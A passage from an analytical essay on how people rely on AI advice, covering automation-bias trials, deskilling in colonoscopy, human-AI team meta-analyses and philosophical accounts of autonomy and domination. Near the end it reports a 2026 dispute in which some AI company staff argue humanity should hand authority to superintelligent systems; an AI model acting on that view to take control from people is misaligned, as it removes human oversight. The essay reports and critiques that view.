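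Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so this gap does not show that they would have done better without them. The group with errors received bad advice on three cases and also missed the good advice that the other group received on those cases. The mammography experiment has the same limitation. Lyell's experiment with medical students is more informative on this point because it included a condition without advice.

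Because the researchers insert the errors, these trials measure how physicians respond to wrong answers but not how often a current model would give them. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again inserted errors into three of six recommendations. Its 72 physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher when they also saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy.

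Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made by itself. They built CORA, a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, the physician answered alone, saw CORA's answer, rated whether the cited passages supported it, and then kept or changed the original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

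In 48 cases the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

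The 15 physicians' answers that changed from right to wrong in this second group do not fit easily into either kind of automation bias. The physicians had read the evidence, and it had misled them. Chanda and colleagues think the danger is passages that concern the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer. A user who can read the source may still need considerable expertise to notice that it does not prove the point.

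### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

Experience helped the radiologists in the mammography study, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the program in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Time pressure, which is central to van den Hoven's account of the niche, made little difference to how often the pathologists replaced correct estimates with wrong ones, but it made the resulting estimates further from the truth. Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on a system.

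In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps to analyse the situation. Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy.

A better system can make its users less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to help assess job applications. Those with the higher-quality AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

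The evidence that explanations help people notice errors is weak. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of its output did not significantly reduce this loss. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why a system might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

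Feedback had a much larger effect in the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants, who were not professionals, answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, respectively.

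People without feedback did not learn to distrust a model that was wrong every time, but they had little knowledge with which to judge its arguments. In a trial of the questions, other students answered only 47% correctly, even though each question had just two possible answers. A doctor who hears a bad argument about her own speciality has more knowledge to judge it with.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the adviser being a machine. In the last of the four experiments, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but the models may have argued better. Gaube and colleagues kept the advice constant by giving physicians advice written by people and labelling some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made these physicians less accurate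 whatever its label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to follow bad advice, although the label mattered a great deal in the trust game.

Asking people about their attitudes gives only a rough idea of what they will do. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports a survey of 610 people in Italy, using the word "algority" for a person's tendency to treat algorithms as authorities. People who trusted automation more were somewhat more willing to see AI replace experts (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to prefer its judgement in criminal cases (0.18), but both correlations are weak. The researchers recruited computer science students, who then recruited others, so over 60% of the sample was under 26. The survey ran from 2022 to early 2024, and participants did not make any decisions with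 an algorithm's help.

People's reported trust can differ from their behavior. In the 2026 pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes rely on algorithms too little. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues documented "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid or overrule an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it performs better than people. Other researchers found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from algorithms, so people don't consistently trust machines too much or too little.

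Both over-reliance and aversion appear in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. Other studies found clinicians who dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use a system at all. Clinicians sometimes lost trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. The Kentucky judges who mostly declined to follow a risk score may have shown this kind of aversion, or they may have had good reasons.

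When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If a pathologist estimates 40% tumour cells, sees a program's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Independent advice about as good as one's own estimate should generally get a weight of about 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people on average give advice a weight of only about 0.3, though general practitioners in one study gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. The pathologists gave the program's estimates nearly as much weight as their own, and their estimates became more accurate overall.

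*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and the others with only their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than either group. The physicians who had access may have rejected good advice, asked the model the wrong questions or misread its answers.

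### Do people decide better with a system's help?

Some of the strongest evidence for empowerment comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. With AI, the system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms.

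The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it did. Screening with AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

The Swedish trial's result does not contradict the laboratory studies in which radiologists overlooked cancers that an AI had missed. The AI could have led radiologists in Sweden to overlook some cancers too, provided it helped them find more than that. But a laboratory study in which radiologists see an unusually large number of AI errors provides little evidence about the balance of benefit and harm in a real programme, which the Swedish trial measured directly.

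Van den Hoven described empowerment as an improvement in both reasoning and decision-making. The trial shows that decisions improved, which matters most for the women screened. But we can't tell from it whether any radiologist reasoned better, because part of the change was in who read which mammogram.

Other fields show a similar benefit on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

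*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses a system of AI agents to find new studies of generative AI and extract their results. By October, the system had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is the same: people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Only 171 of the results come from experiments that tested the AI alone. Most of the others can show that AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI.

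### Why a pair can do worse than the system alone

It may seem odd that a system can make a person better while the person makes the system worse. Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, show how this happens:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

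People were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so following the AI most of the time helped them a lot. But they sometimes overruled it when it was right. In 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would be right 730 times and people working with it 690 times, so they spoiled 40 more answers than they corrected. When identifying birds, they corrected 170 more answers per 1,000 than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across the experiments in their 2024 analysis, the person and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

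The study of skin disease shows in more detail where the losses arise. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply this division of the 736 answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

The physicians alone gave 521 correct answers (70.8%), and CORA alone gave 644 (87.5%). Together they gave 608 (82.6%), well above the physicians' score but 36 answers short of CORA's.

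The physicians kept their own right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong. However, they stayed wrong in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA had the right answer, and in 6 cases they abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's. They accepted good advice and resisted bad advice at almost the same rate, about 64% and 65%. But they had more than three times as many chances to accept good advice, so most of their avoidable errors came from rejecting it.

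If the physicians had resisted every one of CORA's errors and otherwise behaved as they did, they would have been right 625 times, still fewer than CORA alone. Eliminating automation bias would therefore not have been enough to make their final decisions better than CORA's. With perfect judgement about whether to trust themselves or CORA, they would have been right 692 times, or 94%. The physicians were right about some cases that CORA got wrong, but when they disagreed with it, they could not reliably tell whether they were right.

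The figures show that a physician's signature on an AI's answer is no evidence that the answer has become more accurate. This does not mean that a hospital should remove the physicians. Each question in the test had a single correct answer on an answer sheet, and the researchers included only questions for which CORA had found enough relevant material. A physician with a real patient also has to work out what the question is, and some decisions, like Dr. Parker's, can't be checked against an answer sheet.

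Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having both answer every question. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their combined result was positive, but they were too few to rule out chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although the experiments differed in other ways that might explain this.

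The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 tasks in a single session and were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Without feedback, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.17), and with it slightly better (0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (−0.31 without feedback, 0.30 with it). None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

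Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual view of how well people and AI work together is too pessimistic. That may be true of jobs where people soon learn the outcome, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. But many of the operators who most need to learn when a system is wrong never find out. The physicians in the skin disease study did not learn which of CORA's answers were mistaken, and recruiters are usually in the same position. Experiments without feedback may be realistic for such jobs.

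## What happens to a person's skill and freedom when a system usually decides?

An operator who follows a system for years gets little practice at deciding without it. If her skill fades, she becomes less able to notice the system's mistakes, and a system she first relied on for convenience becomes hard to do without. Researchers call this loss of skill deskilling. Few studies have measured it in people at work, and the best known is about doctors in Poland.

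### Doctors tested without the system

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres for about three months before and after they introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the AI ran only on some days, according to the schedule of a larger trial. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

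| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

On days without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. In 1,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

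Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. But detection was also lower on days with AI than before the AI arrived. That difference could be due to chance, or something else may have lowered detection on days both with and without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the decline, and Budzyń and colleagues list the change as a possible confounding factor.

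It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone probably did not affect the results, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. By the same reasoning, a few months of using AI probably did not destroy those skills. If the AI did cause the decline, a lapse of attention seems a more plausible explanation than lost skill.

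A Norwegian trial suggests the same. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
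|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69, lies outside that range, although the two studies counted different types of growth. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors were tested without AI, they were still using it on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI.

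The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance, though, because the experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it and so may never have come to rely on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Hospitals normally keep a useful AI once they adopt it, so the Polish arrangement, in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI, is closer to what happens when a system is down for a day. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for a result from a single study or from a design open to other explanations, and that classification still seems right.

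Evidence from other jobs is older or weaker. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites a 2014 study of similarly experienced auditors, in which those who had mainly worked with a support system were less able to do audit tasks. This comes closer to measuring the effect of long use than the colonoscopy studies do, but firms that buy different software may also hire and train people differently, which could explain the difference. Another study it cites uses self-reports from finance professionals, who said that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided.

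Experiments give firmer evidence about cause but cover much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so this looks like a change in effort or expectations.

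In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, a logic-puzzle experiment, people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, but this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. In *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)*, some learners got feedback meant to make them think about when to ask an AI for help. When they later worked without the AI, they did about as well as learners who had no AI, so the feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill but not produced a gain.

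### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

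The Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else, so it cannot show that they reallocated their skill instead of losing it. But the letter raises the useful question of whether an operator needs a skill to check the system or only to take over from it.

Sometimes checking takes much less skill than doing the work. Someone who has forgotten how to do long multiplication can still see that 48 × 21 is not 10,080, because 50 × 20 is only 1,000. She therefore does not have to accept whatever answer a calculator gives.

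Colonoscopy is only partly like this. If the AI marks a harmless fold of tissue, the doctor can check the mark by looking at that spot. If the AI misses a growth, she can catch the mistake only by searching the whole lining herself, which takes the same skill she would need without AI. An eye-tracking study that both colonoscopy teams cite found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a system, which suggests that some of them were waiting for marks instead of searching.

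Wherever a system can fail to raise an alarm, its missed alarms should be harder to catch than its false ones. An operator can often judge a false alarm with modest skill and a little time, but to notice a missing one, she has to keep doing the job that the system was supposed to take over. The view that people only need enough skill to supervise is therefore too optimistic, because when a missed alarm is dangerous, supervising takes nearly all the skill that the job itself requires.

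People who do not need a skill to check a system's decisions may still need it if the system fails and the work cannot wait. Washington State's prison staff could calculate sentences by hand while programmers repaired the software, because the arithmetic was simple. If a hospital's doctors could no longer find growths without the system, the hospital would have to cancel examinations during a failure, which might be acceptable for a day but not for a month.

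If neither reason applies, losing the skill seems harmless. Buijsman and colleagues say this of a programmer who can no longer write code alone but produces better code with an assistant than she ever did without one. But the loss is harmless only if she can tell whether the code is good, and finding a subtle fault in a large program may again require most of the skill she has lost.

### Autonomy within a field

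Buijsman and colleagues place these losses within a wider account of "domain-specific autonomy", the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular field of skill or expertise. Philosophers usually ask instead how autonomous a person is in her life as a whole. To have domain-specific autonomy, a person needs competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authenticity, which means that the values guiding those judgements are her own. A radiologist could lose both at work and still run the rest of her life as she likes.

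"Epistemic Enslavement and Epistemic Empowerment in Human Reliance on Algorithmic Decisions" argues that AI weakens competence even before any skill has faded, because it seldom gives a sign that it is failing. A person can see that a shovel is damaged or feel that something is wrong with it. An MRI scanner is far more complicated, but radiologists learn its typical failures and will pause a scan if a patient moves or doesn't hold their breath. People can use such signs to decide when to stop relying on the tool and examine it. But a learned model may give its worst answers in the same form as its best ones, sometimes with high confidence.

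The ability at stake is metacognition, a person's capacity to monitor her own thinking, including feeling unsure at the right moments. If nothing prompts her doubt, she keeps relying on the system even when her own values would have led her to stop. Deskilling makes this worse because people who lose practice can also lose confidence. A doctor who has come to doubt her own diagnoses is less likely to overrule a program, even when she is right.

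This helps explain why having the final say helped people so little in many of the diagnosis experiments. In the 1,000-question example, the person beat the system only because she could see a warning sign. Buijsman and colleagues' argument implies that AI tends to remove such signs, and that long use makes people worse at reading those that remain.

Their claim about authenticity is more speculative. They accept that values change throughout life, but hold that a change is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits who she is. They argue that AI can shift people's values without their noticing.

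One of the paper's main examples is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which people used a language model that favoured one side to help them write about whether social media is good for society. Their posts leaned towards the model's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the model's bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it did not. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI and kept making the same kind of error when they no longer had its help.

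The image experiment is about mistakes, though, and a person can pick up a mistaken habit without changing what she cares about. The writing experiment does concern opinions, but on a general topic and in one short session. Neither experiment followed professionals for years to see whether, say, a benefits official who works with fraud scores comes to think of applicants as suspects. This is quite possible, but it would be hard to detect for the reason Buijsman and colleagues give, and the official could also pick up the same attitude from her coworkers.

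In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez respond to a proposal to teach people how AI fails and show them how uncertain each answer is. They call better estimates of uncertainty a step in the right direction but doubt that knowledge and tools alone give users enough support to reflect critically. They think the role an organisation gives the AI matters more.

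The trials with physicians fit this fairly well. Training did not stop the Pakistani doctors from following errors planted in ChatGPT's answers, and ratings of each answer's likely accuracy helped in the later trial but did not fully solve the problem. An uncertainty estimate is also useful only if it is accurate and someone has time to act on it. An official with 400 payments to release by five o'clock, for example, would have little time to check 60 that were labelled doubtful.

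### Three ideas of freedom

Besides being unable to judge well, the operator may be unable to act on her judgement. Philosophers mean three things by freedom, and it helps to separate them here. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers may be addicted, is a good test case. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or even be prosecuted.

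| Idea of freedom | A person is free if | The doctor lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Nobody obstructs or punishes her choices | The authorities threaten her licence because she prescribed more than the program advised |
| Autonomy | She can choose competently, by values that are her own | She cannot tell when a score is wrong, or has come to distrust patients in pain without noticing the change |
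| Non-domination | Nobody has unchecked power over her choices | The authorities have left her alone so far but could punish her whenever they liked, and she could not contest it |

Non-domination is the least familiar of these. It comes from the republican tradition in political theory. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he is still not free, because everything he does depends on the master staying kind. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a dissertation that van den Hoven supervised, argues that this is the idea of freedom we need for thinking about AI. On that view, a person is free as long as she controls any interference with her choices.

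A person can lack one of the three without lacking the others. A controller in fog suffers no interference and may have no one with power over her, but her autonomy within her field is limited because she cannot judge what the display shows. A doctor who knows exactly why a NarxCare score is wrong has the competence she needs but may still be afraid to act on it. Better explanations would help the controller but not the doctor, who needs a way to defend her prescription to someone with the power to accept it.

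### Who is the master?

Rooksby objected that van den Hoven's word "enslavement" is too strong for ordinary dependence. A separate difficulty is that the metaphor implies a master, someone with a will and the means to enforce it, while van den Hoven's definition mentions only a user, a system and a workplace.

For Maas, domination means living under the uncontrolled power of an agent. A runway display is not an agent in the relevant sense, because it wants nothing from the controller and cannot punish her for ignoring it. The definition therefore conflicts with Maas's account if read literally, since it makes the system the master. When people say that a program "won't let" them do something, a person or an organisation has normally set the rule and would enforce it.

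The employer is a better candidate. The Dutch tax authorities decided that officials would see a risk score without reasons, what would follow from a high score, and what would happen to the officials' objections. Employers had power over staff long before computers, but software now lets a manager compare every decision with the recommended one and count the deviations, which a supervisor in a paper office could not have done for thousands of files. Still, an employee can resign, join a union, and sometimes go to court, none of which a slave could do.

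Maas's own answer includes the people who make the system. She distinguishes the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who use it or live with its results. An operator is one of the affected, and her employer, which deploys the system, is one of the shapers. Maas argues that the shapers dominate the affected in sectors such as health care and public administration because they make the decisions about the system, its opacity makes it hard to hold them to account, and existing social structures add to their power while making it hard for others to contest their decisions.

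Maas's account fits some developers better than others. A company that can update a diagnostic program overnight can change what thousands of doctors see the next morning without asking any of them, and that looks like power over their choices. A manufacturer of airport displays also has a lot of power, but it works under public safety rules and cannot single out a controller it dislikes. The account would have to be applied case by case, by examining what the developer could do and who could stop it.

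Maas also concludes that changes to the system alone, such as making it more explainable or inviting voluntary user participation in its design, cannot remove domination. That seems right, since a person can fully understand a power she cannot resist. Explanations still have value, because lacking knowledge is a separate problem from lacking power, and many operators have both problems.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who coined the term "agency laundering", give a reason to doubt the first answer, the tool. In their view, the responsible person can hide behind a tool. If so, saying that an official is "enslaved to the system" risks obscuring the responsibility of whoever chose the system and wrote the rules around it.

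The slavery metaphor has another, less noticed weakness. Slavery took away people's freedom but not their judgement, and an enslaved person could often see that an order was foolish or wrong. Van den Hoven's operator is in nearly the opposite position, because she can quit her job but cannot tell whether the information she acts on is true. "Dependence" fully describes the situation of the controller in fog, who has no master. "Domination" is the better word for the situation of the doctor who dares not depart from a score. The slavery metaphor is least misleading when dependence and domination occur together, as they did for the Dutch officials, though even their master was an organisation rather than a machine.

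### Experts who must agree with a system

An employer can also reduce an expert's freedom without threatening her, by requiring that she and a system agree before a decision takes effect. Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Trust is Zero Sum* that this wrongs her, even if the system performs very well and she keeps her job and salary.

Malone and colleagues start from the idea that trust can be a rivalrous good. If a doctor and a program recommend incompatible treatments, the patient cannot follow both, so trusting one means not trusting the other. They then consider an employer who requires staff to consult the system, defer to it or reach agreement with it before they act. If a worker's recommendation takes effect only when the system's matches it, she has a subordinate role, even if the employer says that the system is only there to double-check. The employer has failed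 to recognise her as an expert whom people can trust in her own right. Following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, Malone and colleagues call this an epistemic harm. It becomes an injustice if prejudice determines who suffers it, for instance if a hospital lets its doctors use their own discretion but makes its nurses reach a consensus with an AI.

Many workplaces already require agreement, however, and few people feel wronged by it. Two radiologists read each mammogram in ordinary Swedish screening, and companies often require two signatures on a large payment. Such a rule need not insult anyone, since it rests on the sensible view that everybody makes mistakes. It also restricts both sides equally, because neither the expert nor the system can act alone.

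What matters is what happens when they disagree. Two radiologists can discuss a scan, and each has to give reasons. When an expert disagrees with a system, the usual practice is to ask her to justify herself, and nobody asks the system to. In that case the rule is equal only on paper. This version of the complaint is easier to defend than the general one, and an employer could meet it by sending disagreements to a third person who looks at both sides. (Malone and colleagues' own remedy is a design they call adversarial collaboration.)

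An expert is also probably not always entitled to the trust she has lost. If the system is more accurate than she is, an employer who relies on it more is responding to the evidence. A rule would wrong her if it ignored evidence she really has, such as the warning sign in the 1,000 questions. Making her agree with the system anyway would treat that knowledge as worthless and produce more mistakes. So in the clearest cases of this wrong, outcomes have not improved as much as they could have. Where outcomes are as good as they can be, the expert may still have lost standing and satisfaction in her work. That is a serious loss, but it is less obvious that anyone has wronged her.

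A system can also affect what people believe when nobody requires them to agree with it. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) defines epistemic agency as the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. It uses the philosopher Patrick Bondy's example of Claire, who grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this. Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI could make it harder for her to change her mind. Somebody could use it to target her with propaganda. It could surround her with people who share her belief, without anyone intending that. Or it could keep showing her statistics that seem to support the belief, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, but don't establish causes.

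Claire remains free to change her mind in all three cases. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to nudging, in which a supermarket puts organic food at eye level and shoppers buy more of it, though they can still buy anything else. His claim is therefore more modest than van den Hoven's earlier claim that a niche compels belief. Rooksby's reply that an operator can always disbelieve a system does not apply to Coeckelbergh's claim.

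The point about statistics is probably the most relevant one for operators. A fraud score expresses a correlation as a number, and an official who sees it before she opens the file will find it harder to read the file as she otherwise would have. Such an influence reduces a person's agency in a way that matters when it makes her less responsive to good reasons than she would otherwise be. Some systems make people more responsive to good reasons. A display that shows a controller an aircraft she had overlooked also shapes her beliefs, but it does so by making a false belief difficult to keep.

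### Delegating by choice

People also hand over decisions because they want to. A woman who has no interest in finance may let a program manage her savings so that she can spend her evenings on music, and she seems no less free than someone who studies share prices every night. Buijsman and colleagues accept that, in many cases, depending on technology reduces our autonomy in one task but increases our overall autonomy to pursue larger goals. They worry more about people losing control over their judgements and values than about people losing the ability to do mental arithmetic or write code.

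Mill, whose ideal of individuality van den Hoven shares, suggests a limit to this. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally respect a person's choices because we care about his liberty, but this choice would end his liberty, and he cannot be "free not to be free". The problem with the contract is that he could never take it back, whereas the woman can cancel her savings program whenever she likes.

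Deskilling makes that test harder to pass than it looks. The right to take back a decision is of little use to someone who can no longer tell when she should, or who could no longer make the decision herself. The woman with the savings program is safe enough, because she can read her balance and hire an adviser. But a doctor who freely chose to rely on a program at 30 may have fewer real options at 50. She still has the right to switch it off, but has much less reason to do so because her own skills have weakened.

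The larger problem with this defence is that operators seldom choose to delegate. An employer or government decides to use a system, and the operator learns of it at a training session. She may have chosen the job, but so had the officials in the Dutch benefits scandal. Choosing to delegate therefore justifies much of people's use of AI at home, but little of its use by organisations at work.

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about handing far more authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They reason, much as in the argument from track records, that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing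 disasters or curing disease, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

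Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said that automating more of these tasks could save lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop automation where it threatened severe job losses or let AI develop its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All of these people run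 or help to run companies that sell automation, so none of them is a disinterested judge of how much automation is safe.

The distinction is useful, and it corresponds roughly to the difference between domination and a loss of autonomy within one field. An AI that governed would have power over people's choices in general. If nobody could check that power, the AI would be a plausible master, which van den Hoven's metaphor of enslavement otherwise lacks. A person who lets a car drive her to work, by contrast, gives up control only over the driving.

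But many of the decisions that operators make are both tasks and acts of government. Scoring an application for childcare benefits is a task that a program can complete from beginning to end, but it is also an act of government for a family that has to repay five years of benefits. The same is true of sentencing, parole and the licensing of doctors. In such cases, whether AI is governing anybody depends not on the task alone but on whether a person with the knowledge and power to refuse the program's result reviews it before it takes effect.

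## What does an operator need in order to have the last word?

A person has final authority over a decision if she can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Her authority is effective if she can use it well, and only formal if the rules grant it but she can't. A doctor who may prescribe more painkillers than NarxCare advises, but could lose her licence for doing so, has little more than formal authority.

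Formal and effective authority came apart long before there were computers. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, describes how this happened in imperial China, where the emperor had the right to decide everything but could not read every report from so large a territory. Much of the power to govern passed to the people who selected and drafted his papers. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had started as messengers came to determine which reports he saw first. Niu thinks AI systems that retrieve documents, rank them and draft recommendations now occupy a similar place. An official still signs at the end, but much of the judging has already happened. (An emperor could at least dismiss his messengers, which few operators can do with their software.)

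Cases in which people overruled a system, or failed to, suggest that five things make formal authority effective:

| What the operator needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
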